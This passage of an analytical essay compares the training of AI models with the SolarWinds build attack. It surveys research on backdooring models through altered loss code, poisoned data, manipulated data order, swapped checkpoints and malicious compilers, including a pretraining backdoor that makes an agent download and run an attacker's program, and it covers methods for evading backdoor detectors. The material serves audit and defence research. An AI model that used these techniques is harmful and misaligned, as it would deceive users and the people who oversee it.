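Treating a resumed run as two builds draws attention to the time between them, when someone could alter the checkpoint. The new machines would then load the altered weights, even if the machines themselves were uncompromised. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signing every checkpoint in long jobs on shared machines so that an attacker cannot force the job to resume from a corrupted one. Google's signing tool supports this but leaves it off by default, because checkpoints can be huge and signing them can slow the run. A resumed run therefore fits the build model, provided that developers record and protect the checkpoint, which they might otherwise regard as a temporary backup.

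A reward model is harder to classify because it resembles both a build tool and source code. Like a compiler, it takes part in the process without becoming part of the finished file. SLSA counts build tools as dependencies, and developers can record a reward model's hash like that of any other tool. But a compiler is supposed to translate source code faithfully, while a reward model determines which behavior the training will strengthen, which is partly the role of source code. A reward model is also the product of an earlier training run, with its own data and platform.

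The answers that the reward model scores further weaken the comparison between a training run and a build. The model being trained writes them during the run, and they depend on its weights at that moment, so nobody can declare them in advance. SLSA formally covers this case by allowing a build to use its own temporary outputs as inputs, but in an ordinary software build those outputs follow from files that existed at the start. If people supply the scores instead, as in the process that the white paper describes, their judgments enter the build while it is running. The white paper recommends including this process in the provenance, since a malicious rater could influence the result. Software builds offer little guidance on how to check such a record, because compiling code involves no human judgments.

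A quantized copy fits much better. Suppose a volunteer downloads a published checkpoint, converts it to lower precision and uploads the smaller file. The conversion is a build that takes the checkpoint as its main input, uses a conversion program as its tool and produces a new artifact. Some groups do much the same with software, compiling other people's programs and distributing the results. The original developer's signature does not cover the new file, so users have to trust the volunteer or repeat the conversion. Repeating it is realistic because Cesarano and Monperrus classify quantization as deterministic, which means users can check the file by comparing hashes.

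Naming is a bigger problem here than the process. SLSA treats the package name as the main security boundary and expects materially different software to have different names. But people often use the original model's name for a quantized copy, even though quantization can reduce accuracy on tasks that need precise calculation. The white paper describes this loss as too small to cause wrong predictions, which seems too strong as a general claim, but it does treat the quantized copy as a new artifact with its own provenance.

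Keeping track of such copies is a large task. Hugging Face, the main public hub, hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The paper also cites research finding that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

### Which parts are exact and which are loose

A training platform has exactly the same place in the process as a build platform. Whoever controls the machines can change the result after others have reviewed the inputs and before anyone signs the output. Publishing a model is also much like publishing a package. A hub can swap the model as a registry can swap the package, and a signature from the developer would expose either swap.

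SLSA's definition of a build allows any number of inputs, which can include a checkpoint from another training run. Ordinary software also combines components from many suppliers. These facts weaken Cesarano and Monperrus's argument that SLSA cannot represent a history with several parents and several organizations. Missing records are a more serious obstacle than multiple parents or organizations.

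The comparison is looser for inputs. The Orion build began with a fixed set of files that people could read and that determined what the program would do. A training run may receive some inputs after it starts and generate others itself, and the code that people review doesn't determine most of the model's behavior. SolarWinds could check its decompiled products against their source code, but an AI developer has no equivalent text to check a checkpoint against.

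Google's view that software defenses should extend to AI is therefore too broad, and so is the skeptics' view that they do not transfer. Cesarano and Monperrus themselves propose ordinary hash checks for deterministic steps, such as data preparation and quantization, and a different kind of assurance for the training in between. SLSA's vocabulary can describe that training, but a defense that relies on fixed inputs or repeated builds may not work for it.

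## Ways to alter a training run without changing the reviewed code

SUNSPOT changed one source file on the build server during compilation. An intruder on a training platform would have more places to interfere, because a training run also depends on its data, the order of that data, and checkpoints stored between runs. The intruder could also tamper with the programs that convert the checkpoint after training into the form that users run.

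The table orders these points by how closely they resemble SUNSPOT. Its last column is an inference from how each kind of attack works.

| What the attacker changes | When | What a later check of the stored files would find |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | As the job starts or runs | Nothing, if the attacker restores the original |
| A library that the training code loads | Before the run | An altered library, if someone compares it with its source code |
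| The order or selection of the data | During the run | Nothing, because every example is genuine |
| The data itself | Before the run | A small number of harmful documents in a huge collection |
| A stored checkpoint | Between runs or before release | A changed hash, if someone recorded the original one |
| The compiler that prepares the model for use | After training | A clean checkpoint |

Most of the experiments used models much smaller than commercial ones, and several are more than four years old.

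### Training code

The closest match to SUNSPOT is an attack that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020). It alters only the code that computes the loss. They call it blind because the attacker knows roughly what the model is for but never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model.

At each step, the altered code first computes the loss on the current batch as usual. It then copies examples from the batch, adds the trigger to the copies, replaces the correct answers with the ones the attacker wants, and computes a second loss. Finally it returns a weighted sum:

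total loss = *a* × normal loss + *b* × backdoor loss

The rest of the training code is unchanged and reduces whatever loss it receives, so the model learns its normal task and the backdoor together. If *b* is too small, the model does not learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its normal task. A blind attacker cannot find good values by trial and error, so the altered code recalculates them during training from the gradients of the two losses.

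The main test used ResNet18, an image classifier, and ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories. The backdoor was meant to make the model answer "hen" whenever a photograph contained a certain nine-pixel pattern, and it worked 99% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 65.3%, the same as without the backdoor. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov fine-tuned an existing model instead, a single pixel or a toy placed in the scene also worked as a trigger 99% of the time, and normal accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

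More complicated backdoors were less reliable. A model that counted the faces in a photograph learned to identify four particular people when one pixel was switched off. It identified them correctly 62% of the time, and its counting accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.9%.

Ordinary software tests would probably have missed the change. In the three most popular code collections for the PyTorch framework, tests of the loss checked only its shape (how many numbers it contained and how they were arranged), not its values. The attack uses extra time and memory, but the altered code can limit this by waiting until training is nearly finished and then changing only some batches. Staff would notice the remaining overhead only if they knew how long the run should take on their hardware, which depends on many things.

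This experiment reproduces only part of the SolarWinds attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov changed the source code itself and acknowledge that inspection could reveal the change. They did not try to swap a file during the run or hide the change from a reviewer. Their results show that altering one part of the training code is enough to plant a backdoor, but not whether an intruder could do so undetected.

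*Becoming the trainer*, by Hawkins, gives separate evidence that intruders can reach the machines. It describes attacks on training systems by IBM's X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to test their defenses. In one attack, the team used stolen credentials with administrative access to Amazon SageMaker, a cloud service for training models, to attach a script to a machine that data scientists used. The script ran when the machine restarted, much as a scheduled task launched SUNSPOT whenever the build server started, and gave the team full control of the machine. In another attack, the team changed a project file in a code repository, and the training system's automation fetched the file and ran it. A reviewer could have found that change, but it gave the team control of a training machine, where later changes might leave no trace in the repository.

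Hawkins did not use this control to tamper with a training run. A full counterpart to SUNSPOT would need both his access and an altered loss computation, and neither work tested the combination.

A swap might be easier to hide in training than it was in the Orion build. Training programs usually read their source files when the job starts and keep the code in memory. An intruder could restore the original file soon afterward, and the altered code would keep running until the job ended. A crash would complicate the attack because the restarted job would read the files again. Unless the intruder's tool was still there to repeat the swap, the run would continue with clean code, but from a checkpoint that already contained the backdoor.

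### A compromised library

Most of the code in a training run comes from libraries that other people maintain. An attacker can alter one of these libraries without changing the developer's own code.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this with a modified copy of Transformers, a popular library for language models. They used it to fine-tune RoBERTa, a small language model, on 10,000 film reviews to label reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was the name of Ed Wood, a director known for terrible films. The backdoored model labeled 98% of reviews containing his name as positive, compared with 53% for a clean model. Its accuracy on the normal task was 91.3%, compared with 91.4% without the backdoor. The attacker did not have to supply the trigger, because anyone who mentioned Wood in a review would activate the backdoor.

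Some published models come with their own program files, which define the model's structure and run during fine-tuning. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker controls only these files. The malicious code looks for secrets in the victim's private training data and sets up a way to extract them later, one character at a time, using a trigger. The attacker doesn't need to know the secrets in advance or prepare the weights, so checking the downloaded weights for a backdoor would not help. Fine-tuning on one's own computer would not help either, because the malicious code runs there too.

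This attack aims to steal data, whereas SUNBURST gave intruders a way into a network. But the altered code is in a similar position to SUNSPOT, inside a process that the victim runs and trusts. Unlike SUNSPOT, it does not undo its changes, so the altered library or model code stays on disk, where someone could compare it with a trusted copy.

### The order of the data

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing any code or data that a reviewer would see. Shumailov et al. (2021) did this in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* by controlling which genuine examples reached the model and when.

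The method works because different examples can change the weights in the same way. In the earlier one-weight model, *w* was 2, and an input of 2 with a correct answer of 6 gave a gradient of −8. An input of 1 with the same correct answer also gives −8, so either example would raise *w* to 2.4. With millions of weights, an exact match is unlikely, but a close one may be enough. Shumailov and colleagues worked out how images containing a trigger would have changed the model, then searched the real training images for a batch with a similar effect. The model learned to respond to the trigger even though it had never appeared in the training data.

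They tested the backdoor on VGG16, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The trigger was a flag-like pattern across the image. In the best case, with batches of 32 images, an attacker who could see the model's weights got the chosen answer for 91% of triggered images. With batches of 128, the rate was 69%. An attacker without that access trained a substitute model to estimate the effect of each batch, and got the chosen answer for 49% to 68% of triggered images. A model without a backdoor would give that answer about 10% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within about two percentage points of normal.

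These figures overstate the attack's reliability. Its success rate varied widely with the category the attacker wanted the model to choose. A less conspicuous trigger made of nine white lines worked only 22% to 34% of the time, even when the attacker had access to the model. By comparison, putting images containing the trigger directly into the training data worked more than 99% of the time.

The attacker also controlled slightly more than the order of the data. For the backdoor, the attacker chose which images went into some batches, so an image could appear repeatedly or not at all. A log of every batch might therefore look odd, although each image in it would be genuine.

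Simple disruption was easier. In one set of tests, an image classifier that normally reached 90.5% accuracy never got above about 31% after the attacker rearranged the images within batches. In another, interference during a single pass through the data still affected the model more than 90 passes later. The damage would be easy to notice in a finished model, but staff might blame it on bad settings.

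The attack code could be in the operating system, the disk, the storage software or the program that picks examples at random. The stored files are therefore clean before, during and after the run, which is an important way that data ordering resembles SUNSPOT. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from, which they say people rarely test. Their 2021 experiments did not include a large language model, so they do not show whether the backdoor would work at that scale.

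### Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison the data without access to the training platform. They may only need to publish documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them. This is closer to altering the Orion repository than to SUNSPOT, except that reviewers are less likely to catch it.

Earlier research usually measured poisoning as a share of the dataset, often 0.1%, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether the share or the absolute number of poisoned documents matters. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

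The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the model's weights). The larger models received more data, at roughly 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

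The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of the training data. Souly and colleagues measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, rather than by a success rate. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text, and the successful attacks produced increases of more than 200. Without the trigger, the models still wrote coherently.

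The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the backdoor worked.

Producing gibberish is a simple behavior to teach a model, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it right after pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns the model into an assistant. In a separate experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German gradually weakened as training continued on clean data.

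A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful backdoor and followed it through the later stages of training. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with up to 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

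The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was the company name, and for 10.5% when it was the rare string.

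Counting the attack as successful if it works once in 32 attempts overstates how reliable it is on any single attempt. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Poisoning hardly changed the models' normal ability. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests when poisoned and 58.3% when clean.

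Larger models were more vulnerable. With the company-name trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Commercial models are far larger. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable but could not afford to test this.

The figure of 250 documents does not apply to this attack. In one run with the rare string, 2,500 poisoned documents led the model to produce the malicious command for only 1.4% of prompts. If the poisoned documents were about the same length in every experiment, the main experiments used about 500,000 of them. The researchers did not test the more effective company-name trigger with small numbers of documents, so the minimum it needs is unknown.

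Such documents may also be hard to filter out. Ordinary-looking text that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact worked much better than sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger (92.7% versus 3.2% with the company-name trigger). A filter could detect the conversations by their unusual format, but plain prose has much less to distinguish it.

Attackers can also reach the data indirectly. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested attacks on agents that learn from records of earlier tasks. The attacks targeted the records, the starting model, and the environment in which developers collect the records. In the last case, the developer's software can work properly and still save poisoned examples, because the environment supplies them. This resembles SUNSPOT more than publishing bad documents on the web does, because the attacker interferes with a process the developer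 runs. The backdoored agents completed normal tasks about as well as cleanly trained ones, so monitoring performance on those tasks would not have exposed the attack.

### An altered checkpoint

A checkpoint in storage is an easier target than a running job, because the attacker doesn't have to act at a particular moment. Hawkins describes replacing stored model files in SageMaker and Microsoft's Azure ML. In SageMaker, the attacker needed stolen credentials with write access to storage but only read access to the training service. An attacker could therefore replace the result of a training run without being able to start or change one.

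The replacement files were in pickle, a Python format that can run commands when a program opens the file, and they gave the attacker remote control of the computer that loaded the model. Hawkins replaced the model entirely as a proof of concept, so the test demonstrated a conventional intrusion rather than hidden behavior in the weights.

Other researchers have put backdoors into models by editing the weights directly, without any training. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attack in which Hong and colleagues set weights by hand and got a more effective backdoor. An intruder with the access that Hawkins describes could presumably upload a checkpoint edited this way. Scanning the file for hidden commands would miss the backdoor, because it would consist only of numbers.

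The effect might depend on when the swap took place. If a developer released the altered checkpoint immediately, users would receive the backdoor intact. If the developer first trained it further on clean data, the backdoor could weaken, as it did in the language-switching experiment by Souly and colleagues.

### The compiler after training

Developers often compile a model before putting it into use, translating its calculations into efficient instructions for a particular chip. Compilation happens after the training run, so it comes last in the comparison with SUNSPOT, but it resembles the Orion build much more closely than training does. A malicious compiler can add something that was not in its input.

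Clifford and colleagues demonstrated this with TVM, a compiler widely used in industry. Their modified version inserted a backdoor into image and text classifiers. The trigger was a pattern of repetition, such as the word "and" at certain intervals, which a person would be unlikely to notice. In one example, the classifier labelled a bomb threat harmless once it contained the pattern. The text trigger appeared nowhere in Wikipedia, so ordinary testing would almost certainly not have activated the backdoor.

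The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on inputs without the trigger. This is less surprising than it would be for a poisoned model, because the compiler adds an explicit rule that the model does not have to learn. The weights and training data remain clean, so inspecting them would not reveal the backdoor. Retraining the model would not help if the developer used the same compiler again.

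In a newer attack, described in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), Chen, Peng and colleagues altered a model so that an official, unmodified compiler would activate its backdoor. They exploited rounding. Computers store most decimal numbers only approximately, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Compilers rearrange calculations to make them faster, which changed a model's outputs by less than a millionth in the researchers' measurements. Such a difference normally has no visible effect, but they built models that magnified it.

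"Your Compiler Is Backdooring Your Model" describes a backdoor that becomes active only when the model is compiled, and reports tests on six models with three compilers and two types of hardware. Before compilation the trigger had no effect, and four detection methods found nothing wrong. After compilation the backdoor worked every time, and the predictions on ordinary inputs were the same as before. Attackers can use quantization in a similar way, with a model that seems harmless until someone quantizes it.

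Chen and colleagues also tested 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found inputs for 31 of them on which compilation changed the answer. They call these inputs "natural triggers", though nobody had planted them. The researchers had searched for inputs on which a model was almost undecided between two answers, so that a tiny rounding difference could change the result. The finding shows that compilation does not perfectly preserve a model's behavior, but it is little evidence of how common deliberate backdoors are.

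An uncompromised copy of TVM would expose the attack by Clifford and colleagues, because that copy's output would lack the added rule. But this check would miss the attack by Chen and colleagues, since every uncompromised copy of the compiler could activate the same backdoor.

### Recorded incidents

Real attackers have also compromised software that AI developers depend on. The known cases differ in what the attackers altered, and most resemble ordinary software attacks more than the experiments above.

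In December 2022, an attacker replaced a dependency of PyTorch's nightly builds (daily test versions). The project kept the real package on its own server, but the attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the public Python index, and the installer chose that one instead. PyTorch's own source code was unchanged. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, note that the compromise allowed the theft of SSH keys, which give access to other computers. Clifford and colleagues cite the same incident as evidence that an attack through a machine-learning compiler is realistic. The incident shows that attackers can get malicious code onto developers' machines through a trusted framework, but this code stole credentials and did not alter any model.

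The Ultralytics incident of December 2024 is closer to SolarWinds, because the attackers altered the released package and left the source code in the repository clean. Ultralytics makes a popular library for recognizing objects in images. The attackers abused the automation that built and published the library, and planted their code through a shared build cache. Users who installed the official release also got a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers on the users' computers. The same access could have let the attackers change how the library trained models.

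ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training jobs of a research project. It denied that the interference had affected its commercial products and called online reports of the damage exaggerated. According to later press reports, ByteDance accused the intern of making unauthorized changes to code. This is the only one of these incidents in which someone allegedly tampered with training runs. However, the intern was accused of sabotage, not of planting a backdoor, and as an insider would have had access that an outside intruder must first obtain.

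Build automation remains a target. Arif and colleagues cite a 2026 source for injection attacks on CI/CD pipelines (the systems that automatically build, test and release software), which they count among real incidents in the machine-learning supply chain. They do not describe what the attacks altered, so the example adds little to the comparison with SUNSPOT, but it does show that the weakness exploited at Ultralytics was not unique.

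In none of these incidents is an intruder publicly known to have used a training pipeline to plant a backdoor in a model's released weights. Such attacks might be rare because stolen keys and computing power are useful immediately, while a backdoor is useful only if the developer releases the model and the attacker can then get the trigger to it. An attacker who mainly wants money has easier options, but an intelligence service might be more patient, as the SolarWinds intruders were.

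A handful of incidents is not enough evidence that nobody has altered a training run this way. SUNBURST went undiscovered for months, even though it had to contact its operators over the internet. A backdoor in a model's weights could stay inactive until triggered without sending any messages, and in most of the experiments it left the model's accuracy on normal inputs almost unchanged.

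## Whether a training run is harder to audit than a software build

An audit determines, with a stated kind of access, whether an artifact came from its declared process. SolarWinds' declared process was to compile the source code in its repository, but the backdoored Orion update did not come from that process. For a model, the declared process is to run specified training code with specified data and settings.

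The definition includes access because access limits what an auditor can find out. Someone who can only send a model questions has little evidence. Someone who has downloaded the weights can examine them directly, and the developer may also have the training data, the logs and the machines.

Auditors can inspect the artifact, the process that produced it, or both. FireEye inspected the artifact by decompiling Orion, and CrowdStrike inspected the process by recovering SUNSPOT from the build server.

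An audit that confirms a checkpoint came from the declared code and data can still miss a backdoor. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned web pages, those pages are part of the declared data, so the backdoored checkpoint passes.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that training is harder to audit than compiling has four premises, and each rules out one way to detect tampering. Some of the premises also hold for ordinary software.

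| Premise | Does it also hold for ordinary software? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can read a model's weights as an analyst reads a decompiled program | No, although decompiling takes skill and time |
| Nobody can cheaply repeat the run | Mostly not, although repeated builds often differ in timestamps and similar details |
| The record of the run's inputs is incomplete | Often, and even SLSA's L3 asks for a full list of dependencies only on a best-effort basis |
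| Tests cannot cover every possible trigger | Yes |

### Reading the weights

An analyst could decompile Orion and follow what each function did. A checkpoint contains billions of numbers, with no labels showing which ones respond to a trigger, so researchers look for statistical traces that a backdoor leaves.

In 2020, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began TrojAI, a program on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has other models to compare, but in large models the traces are too faint to distinguish from chance. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backward from suspicious behavior to the input that causes it. It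 was arguably the more successful approach in the program's competitions, but it needs much more computing power. According to the report, the traditional methods are obsolete for large language models.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that, under good conditions, weight analysis can recover part of a trigger phrase without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned suspect to isolate what fine-tuning changed. For each token in the vocabulary, it then calculates how strongly that change acts on the token in the model's early layers.

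This ranking is nearly useless by itself, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean models:

standard score = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

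In one test, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answer, and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before building new backdoors to test it. The procedure ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added the method's own score to the training loss as a penalty, to keep the trace small while the model learned the backdoor. The backdoor still worked every time, the model's normal accuracy did not change, and the method no longer ranked a trigger token first. The trace was also not what made the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

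The method also needs a base model the auditor trusts and about five clean fine-tunes of it. If intruders had tampered with the pretraining run, the base model would contain the backdoor too, and subtracting it would remove much of the evidence. The experiments also don't cover models much larger than a billion parameters. Khilar cites other research in which a test for poisoned adapters scored a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance.

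Detectors that run the model have done better in some tests. The best one Khilar cites identified 36 of 41 backdoored language models with no false alarms. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research toward a practical scanner for models with published weights.

Investigators who know the trigger can also learn a good deal from tools that examine a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch, so an investigator who found one would still have to establish what it did.

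Even confirming that a model has a trigger may not show whether anyone tampered with its training. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural Trojans" by learning false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, although nobody interfered with the training. A decompiled program is less ambiguous, because a hidden routine that contacts an unknown server is hard to explain as an accident of compilation.

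But readable code did not protect Orion's customers. Thousands of organizations had copies of SUNBURST that they could have decompiled, yet nobody found it for months. Readability became useful only after FireEye had a strong reason to inspect Orion and could then read the code to prove what was wrong.

Model weights are therefore harder to read than compiled software, but this matters mainly when someone is trying to confirm a suspicion. People rarely decompile software they have no reason to distrust, so a model's opacity has less effect on whether anyone notices a problem.

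### Backdoors that no inspection can find

The methods described so far could improve, but in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether there are backdoors that no practical method could detect. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, without the bank finding out.

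The paper compares two training procedures. The honest one returns a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The malicious one returns a classifier and a secret key that lets the attacker reverse the classifier's decision on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm (one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows) can tell which procedure produced a given classifier. An auditor who inspects a checkpoint is also trying to tell which procedure produced it.

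Goldwasser and colleagues proved one result for auditors who can only query the model and another for auditors who have all its weights.

The backdoor that resists detection by queries uses digital signatures like the one on the Orion update. The attacker adds a signature check alongside the normal classifier, which reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model outputs the attacker's chosen answer instead of the classifier's. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof works for any training procedure and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most modern cryptography does. This construction is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who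 reads the weights.

The result for auditors with the weights covers a much narrower type of model, called random Fourier features. The classifier has this form:

h(*x*) = sign of the sum over *i* of *w*ᵢ × cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

Here *x* is the input, written as a list of numbers. The honest procedure picks *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and trains only the weights *w*ᵢ. The attacker picks *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ from a different distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to any input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is about 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is about −0.81. The sum therefore changes sign too, and the classifier reverses its decision.

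An auditor without the key cannot efficiently distinguish the attacker's numbers from ordinary random ones, even with the complete model and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on the same assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple type of network, based on a different assumption.

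This attack closely resembles SUNSPOT. The attacker runs the prescribed training code and data and tampers only with the source of random numbers. A client with mathematical proof that the right code processed the right data could still receive a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers or that several parties generate them together. Both remedies protect the training process because inspecting the finished model cannot help.

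The theorem is still far from applying to large language models. It covers networks with one hidden layer, in which the part that carries the backdoor stays fixed after the attacker chooses it. Ordinary training would keep adjusting that part, which might destroy the hidden pattern. For that reason, Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the method assumes weights drawn from a known random distribution, unlike those of pretrained models, and that the 2022 paper included no tests on a real architecture.

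Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's own. The theorem shows that nobody can detect the tampering, but not that the tampering gives the attacker an advantage over others.

Their own construction does give such an advantage, and it works for networks with many layers. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The key lets the attacker take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost identical. Again, the attacker changes only the first layer's random numbers. But that layer must stay frozen during training, and the later layers must satisfy a strict mathematical condition.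 The experiments are preliminary and use small pictures of clothing.

Khilar reports that other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to pretrained image classifiers. For language models, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but reveals nothing useful about how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the kind of obfuscation the paper needs to be far from practical. Even models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled circuits in that scheme.

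One result favors the auditor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison labeled training data cannot install a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct. If training can teach a model the rule from labeled examples, an auditor with as many labeled examples could learn it by running the same training procedure.

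Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and auditors' models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a random secret key, neither the backdoored models nor the auditors' models did better than guessing, so both the attack and the audit failed.

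In the proof, the auditor has examples already marked as triggering the backdoor or not, which an auditor with no suspicions would not have. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who can change the training randomness or the weights directly, and an intruder on the training platform might be able to do both. Kaneko's result is therefore more reassuring about poisoned web pages than about a training counterpart to SUNSPOT.

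### Testing for an unknown trigger

A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 quintillion phrases of four tokens, so nobody can try them all. Some triggers are conditions rather than fixed phrases. One backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) activates only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy, so a tester would have to think of that combination to trigger it.

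*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured how well auditors can search for triggers, using about 800 purpose-built backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The auditor had the weights and knew which behavior to look for, but had neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Three methods that gradually adjusted an input to provoke the behavior never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

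A much simpler method did recover the triggers. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each entry on about 150 prompts. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. However, an auditor would not know what to add to the list. This hardly matters for a one-token trigger, because the auditor can try the whole vocabulary. For a longer phrase or a style of writing, the experiment shows only that a tester who happened to try the right input would probably recognize it as the trigger.

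Auditors may be able to notice that something is wrong without finding the trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which could justify a closer look. Kaneko got useful results from an existing search tool that proposed likely triggers for the auditor to try on the model. This worked when the trigger required a combination of a few phrases, but mostly failed when it required ten. The tool also had the exact sentence that the backdoor would produce, which most auditors would not have.

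All of this is also true of ordinary software. A programmer can write a payroll system that behaves normally until someone enters a secret password, and ordinary tests will not include that password. The signature check that Goldwasser and colleagues describe could be built into any program. SUNBURST stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation, so a tester who ran the update for an afternoon would have seen no malicious activity.

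The premise about testing is therefore true, but it applies to compiling as well as training. It matters more for models because an auditor who distrusts a program's test results can instead read the code, where a password check is visible.

### Repeating the run

A large training run is harder to audit than a software build because repeating it costs far more than recompiling a program and may not produce exactly the same result. This difference is less useful for judging what would have happened at SolarWinds, which could have afforded a second build of Orion but did not compare one with the release. Training also leaves intermediate checkpoints, so an auditor might be able to repeat only a small part of a run.

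### What the records of large runs contain

The best public evidence about training-run records comes from OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model that Meta trained on 992 GPUs. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the main interruptions and changes, and Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the team's notes, including the full logbook.

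Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months. The team also took more than 100 machines out of service, and it estimated more than 70 automatic restarts from the difference between those two counts. The manual and automatic restarts total over 100, or nearly two a day. *OPT-175B*, a separate analysis, calculates that the job ran only 51.7% to 58.9% of the time.

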